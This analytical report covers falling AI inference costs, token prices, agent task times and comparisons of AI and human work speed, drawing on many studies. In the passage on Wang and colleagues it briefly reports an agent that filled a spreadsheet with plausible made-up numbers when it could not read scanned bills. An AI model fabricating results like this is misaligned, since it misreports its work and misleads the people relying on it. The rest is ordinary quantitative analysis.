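The rate to use in a forecast therefore depends on the task. For coding or maths, 1.7 times a year is a fair upper estimate on data-centre GPUs, but the evidence doesn't support any gain from shrinking models that must recall obscure facts. A small model can look facts up instead, but each search adds waiting time that its output speed doesn't include.

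## Measuring how fast the cost falls

"AI is getting cheaper" can mean that any of three measures is falling. The list price is what a provider charges for a million tokens from one model. The fixed-ability price is the lowest price on a given date for reaching a given benchmark score. The cost per completed task is the total charge for a finished piece of work, so it also depends on how many tokens the model uses.

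The price per token can rise even as the cost of reaching a given result falls, so comparing token prices alone can be misleading. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the saving at roughly threefold. Since the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, each token must have cost about three times as much.

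For one attempt at a task,

cost = new input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price.

The cost per completed task is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, provided the user can tell when an attempt has failed. A model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $4 per completed task, while one that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs $3.33.

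### Token prices in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The table compares its prices with those of other models. The prices of Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder come from Franzen, and those of the cheaper models come from *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which recorded them in September. The last column averages the input and output prices, weighted three to one, a common convention in price studies.

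| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $8 |
| Muse Wonder | $4 | $20 | $8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $12 | $4.50 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $2 | $6 | $3 |
| GLM 5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $2.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 | $0.56 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | $0.15 | $0.47 | $0.23 |

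A token from Fable 5.2 costs about 70 times as much as one from Qwen 3.8 Flash.

Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75% when it released Fable 5.1 in September, but the headline rates don't show this because the base price stayed at $10 and $50 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The Free Press Journal puts the saving at roughly 25% for typical work and up to 45% for work that relies heavily on agents.

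The typical coding-agent request described earlier shows how this works:

| Part of the request | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136,320 cached tokens | $0.136 | $0.034 | $0.027 |
| 5,680 new tokens, written to the cache | $0.071 | $0.071 | $0.057 |
| 444 output tokens | $0.022 | $0.022 | $0.018 |
| Total | $0.230 | $0.127 | $0.102 |

Between June and November the cost of this request fell by 56%, although the list price fell by only 20%. An index based only on input and output prices would show about a third of the saving.

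### Have flagship prices risen?

Prices rose during 2026 but are still well below where they started. The 2023 and 2024 prices below come from Epoch AI, and those of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 come from *TraceBench* (2026).

| Flagship | Date | Blended price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | $30 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 |
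| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | $11.25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $16 |

GPT-6 Astra costs nearly three times as much per token as GPT-4o did, but about half as much as the original GPT-4. OpenAI's prices didn't rise with every model, since *Agent in a Bottle* lists GPT-5.6 Sol, released between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at only $2 and $10.

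Anthropic's increase came from adding a more expensive line of models. Fable 5 launched at double the price of Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A customer who always bought Anthropic's best model therefore paid twice as much in June as in May. The Opus line became cheaper, going from $5 and $25 for Opus 5 to $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5.

### What a task costs

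Artificial Analysis tests each model on the nine sets of tasks in coding, office work and science that make up its Intelligence Index. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task, the most of the 73 models compared. Its price per output token is four times the median for comparable models, and it generated 275 million tokens, compared with a median of 72.8 million, so its output cost about 15 times the median.

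Fable also read 28.3 billion input tokens during the test. These would cost about $226,000 at the full input price but only about $5,700 at the cached price.

The effort setting has a similarly large effect. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real project, Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at high effort. Opus 5.5 at maximum effort scored nearly the same but cost $12.82, though its tokens were half the price. If the two models used a similar mix of tokens, Opus used almost four times as many. Setting Fable to maximum effort raised its cost to $44.70 and produced a lower score than the next setting down, according to Franzen.

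Cheap models can still cost far less per task. In an October test of agents that answer questions from company data, *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task, about 150 times as much as a GLM model at $0.055. But part of the difference arises because the cheaper models do less work. Models whose behaviour the study classed as investigating cost $1.97 per task on average, compared with $0.15 for those that stopped early.

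In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark grew by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. They explain that this cost can rise even while token prices fall. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best score costs ten times as much. The growth rates are based on only five to seven record-holders per benchmark, so the range is rough.

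### Calculating a fixed-ability price

If the lowest price for a given score falls from p₁ to p₂ over t years, it falls each year by a factor of

(p₁ ÷ p₂)<sup>1/t</sup>.

Epoch AI's price data provide an example. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, and cost $37.50 per million blended tokens in March 2023. In December 2024, a small Microsoft model called Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. The dates are 1.75 years apart, so

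(37.50 ÷ 0.12)<sup>1/1.75</sup> = 312.5<sup>0.571</sup> ≈ 27 times cheaper a year.

The measured rate depends heavily on the end date. Gemini 1.5 Flash already beat GPT-4's score at $0.13 in May 2024. Ending the measurement there gives a fall by a factor of about 130 a year, because nearly all of the decline happened in the first fourteen months.

Epoch AI's 2025 study reduced this problem by fitting a trend through every model that set a new low price. On that trend, the price of matching GPT-4's GPQA score falls from $53 to $0.08, a 40-fold drop per year. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and the 40-fold figure therefore applies to a fairly low level of ability.

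The study covered several score levels on each of six benchmarks and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. The fastest declines were the most recent, which made Epoch AI less sure that they would last.

Epoch AI's study used prices per token, which can overstate the fall in cost when newer models write more. As a check, Epoch AI calculated the cost of whole benchmark runs for six of the trends. The estimate that changed most went from a 400-fold fall per year to a 200-fold fall, according to a passage quoted on the blog Simian Words. In February 2026, Epoch AI acknowledged that the study still didn't properly account for reasoning models and was unusually susceptible to distortion by models trained towards the tests. It revised its estimate to a 5- to 10-fold fall per year, which it called very rough.

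### Estimates based on the cost of whole tests

Gundlach and colleagues reached the same range with better data. They recovered token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, then multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They fitted

log(cost of the benchmark) = a + b × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × date,

in which c gives the change in cost over time for models with equal scores. Their main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost.

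| Benchmark | Times cheaper each year | 90% interval | Open models only | Open models, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| AIME, competition maths | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | | |

The last two columns separate the causes. Any company can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Hardware for a given amount of computation became about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining factor of about 3 to better algorithms, including distillation and improved training data. On GPQA Diamond, the total is the product of three factors: 3.2 for algorithms, 1.4 for hardware and 1.15 for the difference between open models and the whole market.

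The software result is much weaker, because it rests on 13 data points. Its interval includes no decline at all, and even a rise.

Coding tasks gave a faster decline on another benchmark. WeirdML contains 19 unusual machine-learning problems, and a model gets five attempts to write and improve its code for each. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months, which is

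2<sup>12/2</sup> = 64 times a year.

Other ways of fitting the line give values between 33 and 145. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per problem, and Llama 3.3 70B matched its score for $0.0014. These figures combine release dates with prices from summer 2025, so the prices used for open models may be lower than those available when the models came out.

Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), the largest recent study, falls between these results. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of about 13 a year. It tracks the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, including different reasoning settings for the same model. By its comparison, this decline is about four times as fast as that for DNA sequencing and six times as fast as that for computing power.

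In the best-known example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the price fell much faster than the study's average. Roodman and Bye estimate that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). That is a fall of more than 80-fold a year. Projecting future prices from this one example assumes a rate six times the study's average.

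### A much slower estimate

An economist's price index in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a different result. It combines 21,024 list prices with an ability score estimated from 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. At constant ability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), making tokens only 1.7 times cheaper each year.

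The whole decline came from new models that offered more ability at similar prices. Half of it occurred in just two months, February and September 2025, mainly because of DeepSeek-R1 and two small versions of GPT-5. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

Zhu also tried to calculate an index per completed task but could not establish a decline. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, so the index couldn't reflect changes in how many tokens a model used. The index also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Roodman's estimate, which makes it a poor test of the 13-fold figure.

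### Why the estimates differ

The table compares the estimates and adds two more. One comes from *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an analysis of Artificial Analysis' costs per task by the company CatalystNeuro. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of cheap models halves every 1.1 years.

| Source | Period | What it measures | Times cheaper each year |
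|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | to early 2025 | Token price at a fixed score | 9 to 900 |
| WeirdML | 2023 to 2025 | Cost per problem at a fixed score | 64 |
| CatalystNeuro | year to August 2026 | Cost per task at a fixed index score | 30 |
| Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | Cost of a fixed score | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of a fixed score | 5 to 10 |
| Du | 2020 to 2026 | List price, cheap models | 1.9 |
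| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Token price at constant ability, all models | 1.7 |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | List price of the same model | 1.07 |

The choice of models explains much of the spread in these estimates. Epoch AI and Roodman follow the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu averages over all models on sale, including those that few people buy. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were poor value, their GPQA estimate fell from 5.3 to 3.8. Weighting models by use raises the estimate. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu's quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold over the year without weighting and about 21-fold with it.

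The level of ability matters at least as much. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell by a factor of 31 per year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7. The first model to reach a new score is usually large and expensive, so later models can reach it for much less. Once small models have been able to reach a score for a year or two, most of that saving has already happened.

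Studies that start in 2023 also include the early market, when OpenAI had few rivals at GPT-4's level. Gundlach and colleagues start in April 2024 and give the later start as one reason for their lower figures. They also count the extra tokens that reasoning models write, which a price per token leaves out. Counting these tokens can make the fall in cost look slower, but results on FrontierMath show that it can also make the fall look faster when newer models use fewer tokens to reason.

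Even the same method can give very different results on similar tests. Gundlach and colleagues cite an analysis by Erol and others in which the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of maths problems and 3.2 a year on another.

For abilities that only the best models have today, the best-supported estimate is that cost falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. For abilities that small models already have, a factor of about 2 is more realistic. Both figures come mainly from tests with short questions. There is much less evidence for long agent tasks, and a forecast for them should allow for a much slower decline.

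### What extra speed costs

Fable 5.2's fast mode runs at up to 2.5 times the standard speed and costs twice as much, at $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens. At the standard speed of 103 tokens a second, an agent would take ten minutes to write 61,800 tokens, and the output would cost $2.47. Fast mode could produce the same output in four minutes for $4.94, which works out to about $25 per hour of waiting saved, before counting the higher price of input. That is cheap if an engineer is waiting for the result, but wasteful if nobody will look at it until morning.

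Opus 5.5 also costs twice as much in fast mode. If OpenAI's double rate applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, its advertised terms match Anthropic's. But OpenAI guarantees only about 1.5 times the standard speed, so a customer who needs the guarantee gets a worse deal.

A simple way to compare these premiums is to write

price multiple = (speed multiple)<sup>x</sup>.

For Fable 5.2, x = ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.76. In SemiAnalysis' test of a DeepSeek model, nearly seven times the speed cost a little less than four times as much, which gives 0.70. Anthropic's premium therefore seems roughly in line with the extra hardware time. If customers valued speed as Erdil assumed, with a power of 3, a provider could charge almost 16 times as much for 2.5 times the speed. Competition may be keeping the premium down, or customers may value speed less than he assumed.

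The same trade-off between speed and cost is unlikely to hold at much higher speeds. In the test by Shan and colleagues, a tenfold gain in speed multiplied the hardware cost by about 30, which means that cost rose as speed to the power of almost 1.5.

Anthropic gives a 50% discount to customers who can wait for their work to be queued, so a million output tokens from Fable 5.2 costs them $20, a quarter of the price in fast mode.

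### Why price is not cost

A provider's price includes a margin, which can change without any change in technology. Anthropic cut Fable's cached-input price by 75% in a single day. It may have found a cheaper way to store and load the cache, but hardware costs don't fall fourfold overnight, so at least part of the cut was probably a commercial decision.

Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern across the market. On competition maths, prices fell 2.5 times as fast for the full sample as for open models alone. They attribute the difference to competition between companies, which they suspect also caused a sudden price drop among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond. A price war can cut margins to zero, or lower if a company is willing to lose money, but it can't keep lowering prices year after year, so the decline in open models' prices is a better guide to how much further costs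 can fall.

Subsidies distort the data too. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models listed at a price of zero because they took these listings to be promotions. Large customers also negotiate private discounts. Zhu warns that buyers' real costs fell faster than list prices if these discounts grew between 2025 and 2026, and more slowly if they shrank.

A shortage of AI chips pushes prices up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, yet demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. A company that cannot serve every customer has little reason to pass on its savings, and each chip it uses for one customer is unavailable for another or for training. Flagship prices could therefore rise in 2026 even if the cost of producing a token was falling.

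Outsiders can't calculate the cost of running a model from a company's accounts. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, but that figure doesn't separate spending on answering customers from spending on training new models. The cost of running an open model is easier to check, because anyone can rent the hardware, run the model and compare the bill with the market price.

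## From token speed to the time a task takes

Claude Fable 5.2 writes about 19 times as fast as people read, but its writing speed is a poor predictor of how soon it finishes a task. At maximum effort, it averages 44.1 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index, which makes it the second slowest of the 73 models ranked by Artificial Analysis. The median for similar models is 12.9 minutes.

Fable takes so long because it writes so much. Its 275 million output tokens on the index were 3.8 times the median, and it took 3.4 times as long. In 44 minutes at its usual speed, it could write about 200,000 words, which would take a person 14 hours to read. Even when a user asks a single question, the answer begins after about 232 seconds, in which a person could read 900 words.

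The time an agent needs for a task has four parts:

task time = model calls × time to first token + output tokens ÷ output speed + tool calls × time per tool call + time spent waiting for people.

*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) simulates agents using the first three parts, of which output speed affects only the second. The speed used in the formula must exclude the initial wait. Artificial Analysis' figures since November include that wait, so adding the first part to them would count it twice.

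The wait for a model's first token can be as long as the time it then takes to write its output. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In a typical Codex step, the first token took about 3.1 seconds to arrive, and writing 184 tokens at about 61 tokens a second took another 3.0 seconds. Even if the model wrote instantly, its time on such a step would only fall by about half.

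### Longer answers cancel faster writing

Epoch AI has counted the tokens that models write per benchmark answer and, separately, timed the answers. The table combines both measurements for GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. The last column divides tokens by seconds, and the seconds include any initial wait.

| Model | Year | Correct answers | Tokens per answer | Seconds per answer | Tokens per second |
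|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 31% | 216 | 8.6 | 25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 47% | 432 | 18.7 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 49% | 588 | 10.0 | 59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 2025 | 66% | 591 | 13.0 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 67% | 797 | 10.1 | 79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, longest reasoning | 2025 | 77% | 13,013 | 163.7 | 79 |
| o3, high effort | 2025 | 82% | 7,607 | 91.5 | 83 |

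Compared with GPT-4, o3 generated tokens 3.3 times as fast, but its answers were 35 times as long, so each one took almost 11 times as much time. If its answers had been the same length as GPT-4's, o3 would have finished each one in under three seconds.

Faster output and longer answers roughly cancelled out even in models that don't reason at length. GPT-4.1 wrote 3.1 times as fast as GPT-4 but 3.7 times as much, so it took slightly longer per answer. Answer length doubled each year over those 22 months, a rate at the top of the range estimated earlier for growth in standard output speed.

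Reasoning then made answers much longer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that extended thinking makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times as long. Reasoning models' answers also grew, from 2,990 tokens for OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to 7,607 for o3 in April 2025, though running o3 at high effort may explain part of the increase.

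The number of tokens needed to reach a given score can also fall. In the FrontierMath example from the discussion of costs, GPT-5.2 needed about a ninth as many tokens as o4-mini for the same score. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) adds that GPT-5.2 was on low effort and o4-mini on high. Someone who needs only last year's quality can therefore save time through shorter answers as well as faster generation.

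Epoch AI finds that, among the models with the best combinations of accuracy and running time, halving the error rate typically multiplies the running time by 2 to 6, depending on the task. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 72% of the questions wrong at 1.1 seconds per question, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got 36% wrong at 6.1 seconds. At the typical rate, cutting errors from 20% to 5%, or two halvings, would multiply the time by 4 to 36. A better model can avoid this trade-off. GPT-4.1, for example, makes fewer than half as many errors as GPT-4 in nearly the same time.

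### Amdahl's law

Faster generation shortens only the part of a task that the model spends generating. Amdahl's law, which computer designers have used since the 1960s, gives the effect on the whole task. If generation takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole task = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s).

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes, of which 40 are generation and 20 are tests and other waiting. If the model generates tokens 10 times as fast, generation takes 4 minutes and the whole task takes 24, which is 2.5 times as fast. At 100 times the token speed the task takes 20.4 minutes, and it can never take less than 20. Doubling the token speed saves 20 minutes, and all further increases together can save only another 20.

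Alderson gives a smaller example, with numbers he calls rough. One turn of a coding agent at 50 tokens a second takes 65 seconds: 40 for the model, 15 for tools and 10 for a person to review the result. Running the model five times as fast, at 250 tokens a second, cuts its part to 8 seconds but only roughly halves the whole turn, to 33 seconds.

The waiting comes from things outside the model. A compiler takes the same time to build a program whoever wrote the code, and a faster model doesn't make a website or database respond sooner. A six-hour training run for a small neural network still takes six hours, even if the model planned it in a minute. Company rules may also require a person to approve a payment or a change to live software.

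Agents and people have to wait for many of the same things, which brings the ratio of their speeds closer to 1. Suppose a programmer spends three hours on a bug and 20 more minutes running tests. An agent that does the three hours of work in two minutes is 90 times as fast at that part, but the tests still take 20 minutes, so it finishes the whole job only about nine times as fast.

### How agents divide their time

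Measurements from 2026 of the share of an agent's time that goes to generation vary widely. At the high end, *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) measured the model's share of running time at 71 to 98% across its benchmarks. *SPORK* (2026) measured tool time at 16% of the total for tasks with business databases, 19% for general questions that need a web search, and 37% for harder web research. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), tools took 13 to 48% of the time, and the software that runs the agent took up to another 9%.

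In other studies, the model took a smaller share of the time. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that local tools took 39% of the time on coding benchmarks and 62% for answering questions from a local document store. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48% of each task's time, more than the tools did. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed ten kinds of agent and found that tools and other software took at least as long as the model in five of them. The simulated desktop took over 70% of the time for an agent that operates a desktop computer. Experiments took 90% of the time for a machine-learning research agent, and some of its tasks lasted several hours.

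The table converts these shares into the limit that Amdahl's law sets when generation takes no time at all.

| Source | Type of work | Share of time on the model | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* | Agent benchmarks | 71–98% | 3.4 to 50 |
| *SPORK* | Databases and web research | 63–84% | 2.7 to 6.3 |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | Coding benchmarks | up to 61% | 2.6 |
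| *AgentCgroup* | Tasks in new containers | 40–45% | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Developers' daily coding | 41% | 1.7 |
| Chang and colleagues | Operating a desktop | under 30% | 1.4 |
| Chang and colleagues | Machine-learning research | about 10% | 1.1 |

The TraceLab row is probably the best guide for software work because it covers real use over roughly eight months. If the model wrote 14 times as fast, which is the peak speedup OpenAI advertises for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, the average request would finish only about 1.6 times as fast.

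Requests vary widely around that average. The median request in TraceLab spent 29 seconds on generation and 0.3 seconds on tools, so faster generation would shorten most requests almost proportionally. But the 4% of tool calls that lasted over a minute made up 85% of all tool time. A faster model therefore saves much of the time spent on short questions and small edits, but little of the time spent on jobs with long builds or experiments.

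These studies count some generation time as tool time. A coding agent can hand part of its work to a second agent, and the log records this as a tool call. In *AgentCgroup*, such calls made up 17% of one agent's tool time. Faster token generation would shorten these calls too, so the limits in the table are somewhat too low. The opposite error is also possible, because TraceLab's tool time includes questions the agent asked its user.

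Over whole TraceLab sessions, agents spent 92% of the time waiting for the user's next message, far longer than generation or tools took. Many developers left sessions open for hours or days, so Zhu and colleagues also calculated the shares with every gap capped at an hour. Waiting for people then took 64% of the time, tools 21% and generation 15%, so even instant generation would shorten a capped session by only about 15%.

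Approvals also add delays within a request. For Codex, 19% of the time between sending a tool command and getting the result was not spent running the command. Zhu and colleagues suspect that requests for approval cause the longest of these delays, but they can't confirm it from the logs.

Engineers can reduce the waiting too, so the limits in the table aren't permanent. Chang and colleagues found that 67% of the search calls in one search service's records were repeated queries. Storing earlier results cut total search time by 19%. A provider can also start containers before an agent needs them, or let a test run while the model writes the next piece of code, but six-hour experiments are harder to shorten.

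### Timing people and AI on the same work

The most direct comparison is *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. The researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and recorded their 48 attempts. They also recorded 64 attempts by four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands.

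On tasks that both a person and an agent completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. This figure leaves out failed attempts, and the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than people's. It also leaves out the time someone would need to discover made-up results, such as the plausible numbers one agent put in a spreadsheet when it could not read scanned bills.

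Failures alone can remove most of an agent's speed advantage. Suppose an agent takes 11.7% as long as a person but fails on half its attempts, and the person notices each failure at once and redoes the task. The average time is then 0.117 + 0.5 = 0.617 of the person's, a speed-up of only 1.6 times.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark includes the checking. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and had other experts compare the models' work with a human's on 220 of them. If a person tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task when the result isn't good enough, then

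expected time = model time + review time + (1 − w) × human time,

where w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. For GPT-5, the model took about 4.5 minutes, review took 109, and an expert working alone took 404. GPT-5's work beat the expert's 39% of the time, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

| Model | Share of work better than the expert's | Ratio, model time only | Ratio, one try with review | Ratio, repeated tries with review |
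|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o was the fastest model and the least useful. It finished 327 times as fast as an expert, but experts who used it would have lost time because they would have had to redo so much of its work. GPT-5 was much slower but saved experts some time. Making GPT-5 infinitely fast would raise its one-try ratio only from 1.12 to 1.14.

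These ratios are probably too pessimistic about GPT-5. They assume that the expert starts again whenever the model's work is worse than a human's, but graders most often rated GPT-5's losing work as acceptable, though below the human's standard. The calculation also includes no time for someone else to review the unaided expert's work. On the other hand, it leaves out the harm from serious mistakes, and graders called about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic.

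*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how much the first assumption matters. If flawed drafts took no time to fix, GPT-5's ratio would be 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109) ≈ 3.6. The ratio can't be higher than that if an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing every result, so the true ratio for this way of working lies between 1.1 and 3.6.

A more accurate model can be worth a longer wait. Suppose a model takes 44 minutes per task, as Fable 5.2 does on the Intelligence Index, and its work is good enough 80% of the time. The 80% is only for illustration, because no one has measured Fable this way. With GDPval's times of 109 minutes for review and 404 minutes for a person to do the task, the expected total is 44 + 109 + 0.2 × 404 ≈ 234 minutes. A person working alone would take 1.7 times as long. Doubling the model's speed would raise that ratio to 1.9.

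*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses the same 220 tasks with stricter timing rules. It times the AI system until each attempt stops, including attempts that lose to the expert or run out of time. The expert's time includes setting up and checking the work. For experts who use AI, it also includes prompting, correcting and waiting for output. These rules make it much harder to inflate the ratio by leaving something out.

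METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how long developers took to complete tasks with and without AI tools. In early 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 issues, and METR randomly assigned each issue to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Their times included prompting the AI and checking and repairing its work.

The size of the slowdown depends on the statistic used. Lijo reproduced METR's result from its public data, then compared total hours instead of typical times and found a 24% slowdown. The data are also consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues. In a follow-up in late 2025, the nine returning developers took 18 to 25% less time with AI, depending on the method. That group is small, and METR warns that selection may have biased the follow-up.

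Such trials are becoming harder to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now use agents on several tasks at once. Like running parallel copies of a model, this raises the number of tasks finished per day without shortening the time each one takes, so measuring tasks per day gives a different speed-up from measuring time per task.

The table shows how each comparison treats failures and checking.

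| Comparison | Speed ratio | Failed attempts | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, agent alone | 8.5 | Left out | Left out |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, GPT-5 alone | 90 | Treated as finished work | Left out |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, GPT-5 with an expert | 1.1 to 1.4 | Expert redoes or retries them | Included |
| Lijo, upper limit for the same data | 3.6 | Free to fix | Included |
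| METR, early 2025, developers with AI | 0.8 | Included | Included |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 1.2 to 1.3 | Included | Included |

An agent working alone on a task it can do reliably is plausibly about 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. When a person has to check everything, the measured ratios fall to between about 0.8 and 1.4. The models measured are all more than a year old, and newer ones fail less often, so the ratios with checking have probably risen.

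METR's better-known time horizons measure the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, though they are sometimes mistaken for measures of speed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) recorded how long people took to successfully complete each of 170 tasks and how often AI agents succeeded, then found the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, that length is an estimate of how long a human expert would take. An agent with an eight-hour horizon could take ten minutes or two days on an eight-hour task.

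### Reducing the time spent checking

If checking sets the limit, more reliable models can speed up work even when they write no faster. In Lijo's model of a careful worker, the time worth spending on a check is

checking time = k × ln(q ÷ q₀),

where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, q is the model's error rate, and q₀ is the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. Suppose finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it costs 600 minutes later. Then q₀ is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. A model that is wrong 10% of the time justifies about 12 minutes of checking per task, and one that is wrong 1% of the time justifies less than a minute.

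But a company can safely skip the check only if it knows the error rate. In this example, it would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. A worker who trusts the model too much finishes sooner but lets more mistakes through. In a study Lijo cites, consultants with GPT-4 and some prompting advice took 26 minutes on a deliberately difficult task, and 60% of them got it right. Those without AI took 38 minutes, and 84.5% got it right.

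A second model can do the checking at machine speed, but that also takes time. Lijo had a small Claude model write short financial briefs and a larger one check them against company filings. This took 3.2 times as long as having the larger model write the briefs alone, and the final briefs had no errors with either method. When Lijo told the checking model that the drafts were wrong 3% of the time, though the true rate was 30%, it checked far fewer figures, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a mistake.

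## Projecting the speed ratio and testing past forecasts

A forecaster can project the speed at which customers will be able to buy today's ability, the speed of whichever model is then the best, or the time an agent will need for a whole task. These change at very different rates. For output speed, the calculation is

future speed = present speed × (gain per year)<sup>years</sup> × one-time steps ÷ slowdown from larger models.

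The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the quantity and the human baseline, and keep both to the end.
2. Multiply the gains that recur. On data-centre GPUs, smaller models with the same ability add a factor of at most 1.7 a year. New GPU generations add about 1.12, if each raises top speed by 25% and Nvidia releases one every two years.
3. Multiply by each one-time step, such as moving to special chips or adopting speculative decoding, unless the present speed already includes it.
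4. Take off what developers spend on larger models and, for task time, on longer reasoning.
5. Check the result against the top speed of the hardware.

### Three projections to late 2029

Claude Fable 5.2 wrote 103 tokens a second in November 2026. For the same level of ability three years later, the recurring gains are

1.7 × 1.12 ≈ 1.9 times a year, and 1.9<sup>3</sup> ≈ 6.9 times in three years.

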